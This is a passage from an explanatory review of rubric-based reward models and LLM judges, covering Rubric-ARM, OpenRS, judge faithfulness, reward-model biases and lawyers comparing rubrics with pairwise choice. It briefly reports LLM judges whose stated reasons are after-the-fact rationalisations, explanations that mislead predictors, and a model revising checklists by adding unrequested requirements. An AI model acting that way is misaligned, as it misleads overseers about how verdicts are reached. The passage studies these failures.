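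People can adopt a generated rubric as their own standard by reading, correcting and approving it. This is practical when a model writes one rubric per prompt in advance, as Fu and colleagues' model does, but infeasible when a model writes new criteria for every judgement during training.

### Rubric-ARM's training loop

Most of the rubric writers discussed earlier had fixed weights. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B. The writer receives only the prompt. The judge receives the prompt, the rubric and two answers, assesses the answers on each criterion, and picks one.

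The rubric writer and the judge both start by imitating synthetic examples. Each round of reinforcement learning then begins by training the judge while the writer's weights stay fixed. The writer produces one rubric for each preference pair, and the judge uses that rubric repeatedly. The judge receives a reward of 1 for picking the answer that the dataset labels as better, plus a reward for explaining its verdict on every criterion in the required format.

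Next, the judge's weights stay fixed while the writer learns. The writer produces several rubrics for a prompt, and the judge uses each one to choose between the answers. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the labelled answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the writer more likely to produce the successful rubrics, and the next round begins with new data.

One test prompt describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is physically or psychologically violent. One answer discusses armed conflict and the other discusses thumb wars. The rubric generator in Rubric-ARM made it a "hard rule" that the response must address thumb wars, so the system's judge correctly picked the second answer. JudgeLRM, a judge trained to reason without a rubric, picked the one about armed conflict.

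Training starts with the judge because a poor judge gives the rubric writer misleading rewards. If the judge picks correctly 60% of the time with a good rubric, that rubric gets no reward in 40% of attempts. The variance of this reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct choice, so it falls from 0.24 at 60% to 0.09 at 90%. The writer's training is also noisy because different rubrics have different chances of success. The judge's training avoids this source of noise by using a fixed rubric for each pair.

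When Xu and colleagues trained the writer first, average accuracy on ten benchmarks fell from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of the drop came from one benchmark of precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine, the average fell by 0.8 points, so the training order seems to matter much less for most tasks.

The paper's reported average gain of 4.7% is 4.7 percentage points over Rubric-RM, which scored 70.1%. Rubric-RM also has a writer and a judge, but they learned separately by imitation. Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% when it wrote rubrics and judged without special training, so imitation probably accounts for more of the improvement than reinforcement learning. The comparison with Rubric-RM can't show how much of the 4.7 points came from alternating between the models and how much came from using reinforcement learning at all.

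Rubric-ARM's judge uses a rubric that people can read and edit. But the model that writes the rubric learns its criteria from preference labels, and its reward depends only on the judge's choice. A criterion about bullet points would therefore receive full reward if it reliably led the judge to choose the answer labelled as better.

### A meta-rubric at Alibaba

OpenRS keeps more of the standard in text. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of them from Alibaba's Qwen application team, use a general-purpose judge with no extra training. The judge follows a "meta-rubric", a guide to writing criteria that sets out which qualities to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable.

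For each pair of answers, the judge lists the important differences and writes weighted criteria about them. It then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program calculates the weighted average. If the first answer is slightly better on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse on one with weight 1, the result is (3 × 1 − 1 × 2)/4 = 0.25, so the first answer wins narrowly. Separate programs check requirements such as word limits and can block an answer or adjust its reward.

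During training, the judge compares one randomly chosen answer from each group with all the others. A group of 16 therefore needs 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

Experts wrote the first version of the meta-rubric. A language model then proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the researchers kept the versions that best matched human choices on about 2,000 pairs. People can adapt the final meta-rubric to a particular field by studying the judge's mistakes and editing the text.

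Evaluation still depends on how the judge interprets the text, so Jia and colleagues go too far when they say that "all evaluation policy lives in editable text". People control the meta-rubric, but the judge writes the criteria for each pair after seeing the answers, so those criteria could be rationalisations.

Replacing a scalar reward model with OpenRS improved policies on public benchmarks and in Alibaba's internal tests. These research experiments show how a team at a leading laboratory combines the parts, but not how Alibaba trained its released Qwen models.

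The table applies the four questions to each system.

| System | Where the standard is | What applies it | How it represents quality | How to change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Principles, then network weights | Judge labels pairs, reward model scores answers | One number | Edit principles, relabel, retrain |
| Rule-based rewards | Propositions, fitted weights and a helpfulness reward model | Judge and reward model | Probabilities, then one number | Edit propositions, refit weights |
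| ArmoRM | Network weights, under 19 names | Reward model | 19 ratings, then one number | Collect new ratings, retrain |
| RewardAnything | Principle in the prompt | Generative reward model | Reasoning, scores and a ranking | Edit the principle |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Network weights, plus principles it writes each time | Generative reward model | Critique and scores from 1 to 10 | Relabel answers, retrain |
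| Rubric-ARM | Rubric from a trained writer | Trained judge | Assessment of each criterion, then a choice | Edit the rubric or retrain the writer |
| OpenRS | Meta-rubric, plus criteria for each pair | General-purpose judge and programs | Comparison on each criterion, then one number | Edit the meta-rubric |

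## Reading and changing the standard

Developers often choose rubrics because people can read and edit them. Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics make assessment "transparent and decomposable", whereas scalar reward models collapse several qualities into one coarse signal. But rubrics are more transparent in some senses than in others.

### Three meanings of interpretability

Calling a standard interpretable can mean that people can read it, that they can explain why an answer got its score, or that they can predict how the scorer will treat new answers. In the head-injury rubric, for example, anyone can read that emergency care has the largest weight. When a thorough reply gets 0.66, the judge's verdicts explain the score by showing that the reply lost the marks for emergency care. But the rubric doesn't settle whether "have a doctor look at him today" counts as emergency care, so a reader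 can't be sure how a reply with that advice would score.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), judges used yes/no checklists to assess security reports on simulated cloud systems, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. The judges passed 95.8% of the correct reports when using six-item checklists written by hand, but 4.2% when using twelve-item checklists written by Claude Opus 5.5, mostly because the longer checklists required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problems.

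A checklist of reasonable items can still fail many correct reports. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports will pass all ten (0.95¹⁰). When the researchers multiplied the items' individual pass rates, they came within 2 points of the actual pass rate. Developers can therefore predict scores under a rubric quite well, but they need data on how the judge applies each item, not just the text of the items.

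The same study divides responsibility for each failed report among the checklist items the report doesn't meet. If items are added to an empty checklist in random order, the report fails as soon as the checklist includes one it doesn't meet. If there are three such items, each is equally likely to come first, so each gets a third of the responsibility. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Adding up these shares over all the correct reports shows which items are most responsible for wrongly failing them.

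Such explanations are only as sound as the judge's verdicts on the items. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the conversations and answers unchanged. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, since an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But the low rates suggest that the judge often failed to apply the criterion as written.

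Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the answers, and it did better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

### When a judge's explanation is not the reason

An LLM judge can write a reason for every verdict, but the reason may not describe how it reached that verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch require their judges to give reasons, though they warn that these are after-the-fact rationalisations and can't replace human review.

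Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tested this with five small open models as judges. The judges compared two summaries that were paraphrases of each other, one labeled as coming from an LLM and the other from an older kind of program. When the researchers first gave the wrong labels and then corrected them, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had not changed.

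In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Between 30% and 55% of the judges' explanations then used language that fitted the padding, such as treating length as detail. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the share to between 48% and 70%. It fell to between 15% and 26% when they had to write down evidence for each criterion, with quotations, and score from those notes alone. The study reports no confidence intervals, but the differences are large. They suggest that a list of criteria can give a judge more ways to rationalise unless it also has to collect evidence before scoring.

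An explanation can also be correct when the verdict is wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, describe a Korean criterion requiring that a counsellor not finish the final turn without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the counsellor did summarise, then marked the criterion as violated. A reviewer who checked only whether the explanation matched the conversation would miss the mistake.

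*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, models' explanations of their own choices help others predict the models' behaviour. However, about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and 15% from two very small ones, misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than act and kill four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. Predictors that relied on this principle got its behaviour wrong.

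A developer can test a judge's explanation for a score. If the explanation is that an answer lost marks for lacking a source, adding a source should raise the score. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) partly automates this kind of testing. Its method proposes concepts that count for and against a verdict, then checks that they are causally grounded in the judge's input.

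### What reward models encode

To find out what a reward model rewards, researchers have to study its scores or its internal workings. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models, including ArmoRM and the Skywork model from the checklist study, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

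The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The website covers more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, the models' agreement averaged 0.29 with people and 0.55 with each other. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

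In one disturbing result, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If annotators reject hateful answers, the model may learn to give low scores to the names of the groups those answers attack. No sensible developer would write such a criterion in a rubric. However, the website's visitors aren't representative, and one-word answers lack context, so the models may score these words differently in full answers.

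Reward models can also inherit values from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama tend to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma tend to favour words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models have the same tendencies.

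To rule out other causes, the researchers trained reward models from both families on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 pairs substantially reduced the gap, but a similar one between Qwen and the other two families remained after that many. A developer who wants to know which responses a reward model scores highly therefore has to test the finished model, even if the annotators' instructions and labels are public.

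Other researchers look inside the reward model, whose hidden state mixes many concepts in the same set of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, ideally with one recognisable concept per feature. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that developers can trace a score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features that respond very differently to chosen and rejected answers in safety data, then uses GPT-4o to label which of them concern safety. These labels are GPT-4o's interpretations, so they need testing too.

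An explanation of a reward model's score can match the model's preference without identifying its cause. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the winning answer, which should lower its score. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, although 92% correctly indicated which answer the reward model had preferred. Some of the failures may be due to clumsy rewriting of the answers.

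### Removing the reward for disclaimers

Suppose a chatbot ends every answer with a reminder to consult a professional, even when a user asks how long to boil an egg. The developer wants to stop rewarding unnecessary disclaimers.

If the scorer uses a rubric, the developer can delete the criterion or change its weight. Suppose the egg rubric gives 1.0 for the correct time, 0.7 for explaining how to stop the egg cooking, and 0.3 for the reminder. An answer with only the time and the reminder gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65, or 1.0/1.7 = 0.59 if the reminder criterion is deleted. An answer with the time and the cooling advice but no reminder rises from 0.85 to 1.0. Deleting the criterion also makes each remaining one a larger share of the total, so the correct time is now worth 59% of the marks instead of 50%.

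Deleting a criterion that rewards disclaimers takes a minute in one rubric. It takes much longer when thousands of prompts each have their own rubric, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The developer would have to find every criterion about disclaimers, or change the instructions for writing rubrics and regenerate them all, which could alter unrelated criteria. Deleting the criterion may also not be enough, because the judge could still give credit for a disclaimer under another criterion, such as "gives responsible advice".

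For a judge that gives one overall score, the developer can add a sentence to its prompt, such as "Give no credit for disclaimers the user doesn't need." One sentence covers every question, so this can take even less work than editing rubrics. But the judge has to decide which disclaimers are unnecessary, and it may also start to mark down useful warnings or honest expressions of doubt. With only an overall score, the developer can't tell which of these the judge is marking down.

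The same test works for both edits. The developer adds an unnecessary disclaimer to copies of some answers, then scores the originals and the copies before and after the edit. After the edit, the copies should no longer score higher than the originals. Another set of answers should contain disclaimers that users need, such as a warning about a head injury, so the developer can check that the scorer still rewards them. The developer should also re-score a varied set of ordinary answers to see what else the edit changed. Scores from before the edit are not comparable with new ones, so older models in a ranking need scoring again.

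When a judge gives a separate verdict on each item, an edit to one item may have little effect on the others. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, putting the same item in a longer or shorter checklist changed 2.1% to 3.5% of the judge's answers to it, about as much as running the judge again did.

For a reward model, the developer first has to find out whether it rewards disclaimers at all. He et al. found that one model, RM-Mistral-7B, tended to reward caveats and precise-looking ranges of uncertainty. In their example, an answer says to expect about 70% accuracy, and the rewritten version adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will be close to this. The addition sounds careful, but nothing in the question supports it.

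To correct such biases, He and colleagues took existing preference pairs and rewrote only the worse answer to include the unwanted feature. They checked that it was still worse, then trained the reward model on the new pairs. For comparison, they trained a copy of the model on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows percentage scores for two reward models. RewardHackBench tests whether features such as flattery, style or off-topic material mislead a reward model, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy.

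| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B), RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B), JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Ordinary pairs also produced most of RM-Mistral-7B's 8.5-point improvement, so the targeted pairs account for only about 2.5 points. There were also small side effects: RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points on JudgeBench, and the Skywork model's resistance to flattery fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

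The obvious danger with disclaimers is that the reward model learns to penalise all of them, so the new data should include pairs in which a necessary warning makes an answer better. The developer should also test for overconfidence, because a model that learns to penalise caveats may start to favour answers that sound too certain. This bias is already common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality reward models. Adjusting a model's internal representations after training reduced some biases with few labelled examples, but did not work for others. Where it works, it should cost much less than collecting pairs and retraining.

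### How rewording changes verdicts

Rubrics are easier to edit than reward models, but it can be hard to know what an edit has done. For example, a developer might address the disclaimer problem by adding the criterion "Does not include a disclaimer unless the question involves a real risk". This criterion contains a negation and an exception, and judges have trouble with both.

Han and Kim wrote each of 12 criteria for support conversations in four forms. The affirmative and negated forms had the same meaning, and so did a conditional form ("if the client has not asked for advice…") and one with an exception. The odds that two judges would disagree were 5.6 times higher for the negated, conditional and exception forms than for the affirmative one. Individual judges also gave different verdicts to two forms with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases, so at least one of the two verdicts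 must be wrong. The table shows how often this happened on short test conversations that the researchers constructed.

| Judge | Korean rubric (%) | English rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 24.3 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

Some of these changes are random, since the judges, especially GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes give different verdicts on identical requests. The six judges are cheap models with little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, which did reason, gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of Korean cases and none of the English ones. Claude wrote the criteria and no human checked them, which may have helped the Claude judges. Writing criteria affirmatively where possible still seems wise, for example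 "Limits disclaimers to questions that involve a real risk".

The numbers on a scale can also influence a judge independently of their written definitions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors*, reversed scales so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, then converted the scores back. When Gemma-4-31B scored news summaries twice, it gave the same score 97.7% of the time if both scales were normal and 80.8% if the second was reversed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, so much of its apparent sensitivity to the reversal was ordinary inconsistency. Reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though few developers would reverse a scale this way.

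Rephrasing or reordering the criteria can also change the scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's scores tended to shift more when the method relied directly on the rubric's text than when the researchers first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusted the distribution of scores.

A clearer rubric doesn't necessarily make LLM judges agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the parts of rubrics that five judges disagreed about most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, rose by 0.069), but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. The rewriting had apparently helped the judges settle on a shared reading that still differed from the experts'. On medical conversations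 and general chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Asking a model to improve a whole rubric can be much worse. Asgari and colleagues told Claude Opus to review the hand-written security checklists for ambiguity and gaps. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, because the model had added its own requirements. In a different set of checklists, the model removed a question about whether the report covered every other real weakness, calling the question "vague". Detection of omissions that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated fell from 100% to 25% or less.

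When Opus revised its draft checklists after seeing 36 reports that humans had labelled "pass" or "fail", the share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to over 80%, and the checklists still caught all the flawed reports they had caught before. But a small test set can miss harmful revisions. One later revision changed no verdict on the 36 reports, yet cut the pass rate for correct reports on other systems from 96% to 71%. Asgari and colleagues also cite evidence that natural-looking rubric edits can bias a judge without changing its benchmark scores, and that this bias can carry over into training.

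Asgari and colleagues conclude that the rubric affects strictness far more than the judge does. But their judges were all Claude models, and in *RubricEval*, judges using the same checklists gave the same answers very different scores. A developer who changes a rubric should therefore test it with the judge that will use it.

### Correcting a policy after training

Correcting the rubric, even perfectly, does not change a policy that has already been trained, because the policy's weights still reflect the old standard. The policy no longer needs any scorer once training ends, and developers usually treat reward models as "disposable intermediaries", in the words of Christian and colleagues (2025).

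A formula that Christian and colleagues give in their 2026 study makes this precise. Many training methods reward the policy while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result is

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where β sets how much the reward counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. Suppose the starting model adds an unnecessary disclaimer half the time, and a faulty rubric gives answers with disclaimers a higher reward, so that β times the difference is 2. Training multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the policy now adds one 88% of the time.

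The developer then corrects the rubric so that disclaimers earn nothing, and continues training from the current policy. The difference in reward is now zero, and exp(0) = 1, so by the formula the rate stops rising but stays at 88%. To get back to 50%, the developer would have to penalise disclaimers as strongly as the old rubric rewarded them, or retrain the original model with the corrected rubric.

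A penalty on disclaimers may also have little effect in GRPO, because it cancels out when every answer in a group has one. If the policy adds a disclaimer 99% of the time, independently for each answer, then every answer will have one in about 85% of groups of 16 (0.99¹⁶). The developer could instead write or generate answers without disclaimers and use them as the chosen answers in preference pairs for DPO.

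The old standard can also return if the developer asks the trained policy to write or revise the next rubric. The policy may require disclaimers, much as Claude Opus added advice that the security task hadn't asked for. A person should therefore check new criteria against labelled answers, and test the retrained policy on both questions that need a disclaimer and questions that don't.

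## Whether quality can be written down as criteria

Before a developer can edit or test a written standard, someone has to write it. The argument that this is possible has four premises:

1. The quality of an answer divides into parts.
2. People can name those parts before they see the answers.
3. A judge can assess each part separately.
4. A rule can combine the separate verdicts into a score that matches the quality of the whole.

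If one of these premises is false for a task, rubric scores can be wrong no matter how capable the judge is. Chen and colleagues build several of them into their definition of a rubric, but defining a rubric this way doesn't show that its criteria capture the quality of an essay or a legal memo.

Teachers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that fixed criteria often distort grades for work with no single correct form. Sadler exempts some tasks, such as devising a method for solving a class of problems, where three criteria may cover everything that matters: whether the method works, how efficient it is, and how well it copes with difficult cases. Whether the premises hold therefore depends on the task. Sadler draws mostly on conversations with university teachers and earlier research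 on judgement, which are better evidence of how the premises can fail than of how often they do.

### Wholes and parts

According to Sadler, teachers sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. The overall impression may be wrong, or the rubric may lack a criterion, so these cases don't prove that quality can't be broken down into criteria. A eulogy could meet every item on a list about structure, accuracy and length and still be bad because it is cold, but the rubric's developer could then add an item about warmth.

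Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or one that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The *Rubricon* method's search for gaps automates something like the second half of this test. Each counterexample suggests a new criterion, unless nobody can say what is wrong with the work.

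### Naming the parts in advance

Sadler describes a collection of more than 50 criteria for written work, taken from published lists, whereas a typical rubric has between 6 and 12. Some essays will therefore have an important strength or weakness that the rubric doesn't cover. A teacher who notices one can't easily take it into account, because publishing the criteria amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. Developers who use a rubric to train a model have made no such promise, so if they notice a gap, they can add the missing criterion and score every answer again.

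A quality that people recognise but can't describe is harder to deal with. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of understanding tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience rather than from written accounts. Sadler thinks some criteria may be impossible in principle to put into words. This is hard to test, because someone may later find a way to describe a quality that nobody can describe today. But if Sadler is right, preference pairs have an advantage for such qualities, because annotators only have to choose between two responses.

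People may also need to see answers before they know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants edited. They then graded outputs as good or bad while the tool wrote automatic checks and kept those that best matched their grades.

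Eight of the nine participants were pleased with how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Another, unsure how to treat names taken from hashtags, said that "it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Although people need criteria to grade outputs, grading also helps them work out what those criteria should be.

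The study concludes that nobody can completely settle the criteria before people judge outputs. That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people who spent about an hour on someone else's task, and they might have had firmer views about their own products. But their criteria changed even though extracting names from tweets is far simpler than judging a legal memo. Some changes may not have been improvements. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered what they wanted, or they may have grown used to the model's mistakes.

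A sensible response is to read a sample of answers before writing criteria, and to expect to revise them. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. The methods of Shen and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues automate this approach by generating criteria from sample answers.

Users also leave much of what they want out of their prompts. Chen and colleagues have a category for rubrics that cover these unstated expectations, and *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI research agents, appears to be one of their examples. Unstated expectations aren't necessarily hard to write down, though. The user who asked about savings didn't tell the model to ask for the interest rate, but the people who wrote the rubric in *RubricBench* knew that a good answer would ask for it. A rubric author who knows enough about the subject can write expectations like this one as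 criteria.

### Judging each part separately

In a halo effect, a marker's overall impression influences the scores on individual criteria. Sadler cites a 1963 account of marking school writing, in which inexperienced markers first chose a total from their general impression and then divided the points among the criteria. University teachers do something similar when they adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think is right, so the completed rubric appears to explain a grade they had already chosen.

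Criteria also overlap. Sadler reports that after scoring several criteria, teachers often find little left for the remaining ones to measure. Two teachers may also give the same total but disagree about the individual criteria, partly because many combinations of scores add up to a middling total, while only one adds up to the maximum. Agreement on totals is therefore weaker evidence of a shared standard than it seems.

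LLM judges have an advantage over teachers here, because a developer can check each criterion in a separate call so that the verdict on one can't influence the verdict on another. But the judge still reads the whole answer every time, so an impressive style could improve every verdict, especially on a vague criterion such as "the reasoning is clear".

### Putting the parts back together

A weighted sum assumes that the value of meeting one criterion doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a confident tone makes a correct answer better and an incorrect one worse. A positive weight on confidence rewards confident mistakes, while a negative one penalises confident correct answers. Sadler calls such effects interactions and notes that six criteria allow 15 between pairs alone. A developer who spots the one between confidence and correctness can add the criterion "is confident only where the answer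 is correct", but few people would think of all 15.

Expert markers may also use rules that no weighted sum can reproduce. A conjunctive rule requires work to reach a minimum level on every criterion, while a disjunctive rule requires a high enough level on at least one. Sadler suggests that a marker may apply different rules at different grades without realising it, for example by giving the top grade to an essay so original that its faults hardly matter.

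Sadler acknowledges research in which a simple formula matched or beat expert judges, and in which equal or even random weights did nearly as well as carefully fitted ones. Sadler doubts that these results apply to grading, because an essay has no later outcome, comparable to a medical test result, to check its grade against. This objection is fair, but it also applies to holistic grades, because without an independent check nobody can show that the teacher's overall impression was right and the formula wrong.

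### One fixed list for every task

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, make a mathematical argument against fixed criteria. They treat the true quality of an answer as a number, R, that varies across prompts and answers. Each criterion is another such number, and the rubric predicts R with a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant. They prove that for any finite list of criteria, there is some R for which

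smallest possible average of (R − weighted sum − constant)² = variance of R

The right-hand side is the error from guessing the average quality for every answer, so for that R the rubric is useless whatever its weights.

In the proof, the weighted sums of n criteria cover at most n dimensions of the space of possible quality measures. With enough different prompts and answers, that space has more than n dimensions, so it contains a direction at right angles to every criterion. A quality measure that varies only in that direction is uncorrelated with any of the weighted sums.

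Suppose the list has one criterion, "uses bullet points", and the tasks are to write a recipe and a letter of condolence.

| Answer | Uses bullet points | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe with bullet points | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe without bullet points | 0 | 0 |
| Letter with bullet points | 1 | 0 |
| Letter without bullet points | 0 | 1 |

The average quality is 0.5 with or without bullet points, so no weight on the bullet-point criterion predicts quality better than guessing 0.5 every time. That guess has an average squared error of 0.25, which is the variance of the true quality.

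Prompt-specific rubrics solve this problem by rewarding bullet points in the recipe and penalising them in the letter. A better general criterion, "uses a suitable format", would also solve it. The theorem allows for this because it proves only that any given list of criteria misses some quality measure R. It doesn't prove that any one measure is missed by every list, and adding R itself as a criterion would reduce the error to zero. R also need not be a measure that anybody cares about.

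Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their own method, in which a language model writes new criteria for each prompt. But the same proof applies to the possible answers to a single prompt, so any finite rubric for the head-injury question also misses some imaginable measure of quality. The theorem therefore shows neither that prompt-specific rubrics fail in practice nor that they are better than fixed ones. Gupta and colleagues describe their theory as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how those criteria perform in real settings. Chen and colleagues go further and cite the work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle with complex reward functions, but the theorem doesn't depend on complexity, as the recipe and the letter show. *Rubrics as Rewards* provides better evidence for prompt-specific criteria, because policies trained on a generic rubric did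 worse in its experiments.

### Comparing whole answers

In comparative judgement, judges look at two pieces of work and choose the better one, usually without scoring separate criteria. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. In Thurstone's model, each item makes an impression that varies randomly around a true value, and the judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. In a simple version,

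P(A preferred to B) = Φ((a − b)/s)

where a and b are the true values, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with the sigmoid in place of Φ. Comparison also removes differences in severity, since a marker who gives everyone five points too few would still pick the same winner.

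Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed comparative judgement as an alternative to marking, arguing that one overall judgement is sometimes better than the sum of many "micro-judgements" about separate questions. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, later had 23 teachers and examiners rank 564 geography essays by comparing them in pairs. There are 158,766 possible pairs, so an adaptive method uses the results so far to choose which pairs to compare next. The ranking had a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. The statistics also identify judges whose choices differ from what the rest of the data predict.

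Choosing pairs adaptively can inflate the reliability figure, as Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment warned in 2015 after running simulations. Even an uninflated 0.97 would show only that similar judges would produce a similar ranking, which they could do because they share a bias. *Comparative Judgement*, a page from the English exam board AQA, calls the method useful for research but impractical on a large scale because of the time and resources it needs.

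### JudgmentBench: lawyers with and without rubrics

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a study of 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks, which included revising an indemnification clause and preparing questions for a client interview, came from a private benchmark built by the legal AI company Harvey. Each task had an expert-written rubric that gave points for good features and deducted them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

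To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed a ranking of answers that didn't depend on either one. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. The lawyers alternated methods between tasks and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

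| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of single judgements matching the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks with "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median minutes per judgement | 1.92 | 4.73 |

To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, used them to rank the three levels, and compared that ranking with the intended one. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random rankings average 0. Guessing on single judgements gives 0.5 on average.

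Pooling makes the difference between the methods look much larger. The lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 67% of the time and the choices are independent, the majority will be right 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores also removes random variation, but, as Yang and colleagues point out, the result approaches the order the rubric produces on average, which may be wrong. The pooled gap is more relevant to a benchmark that averages many judgements, while the smaller, unpooled gap is more relevant to a training reward that comes from one or two.

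The time saving also depends on the number of answers. At the lawyers' median speeds, scoring a group of 16 with a rubric would take 76 minutes, and comparing all 120 pairs would take 230 minutes. Comparing one answer with each of the others, as OpenRS does, would take 29 minutes. These figures exclude the time to write the rubric.

The researchers repeated the experiment with eight LLM judges, and all eight matched the intended order more often with pairwise choices. The table shows, for five of the judges, the share of single judgements that matched.

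| Judge | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
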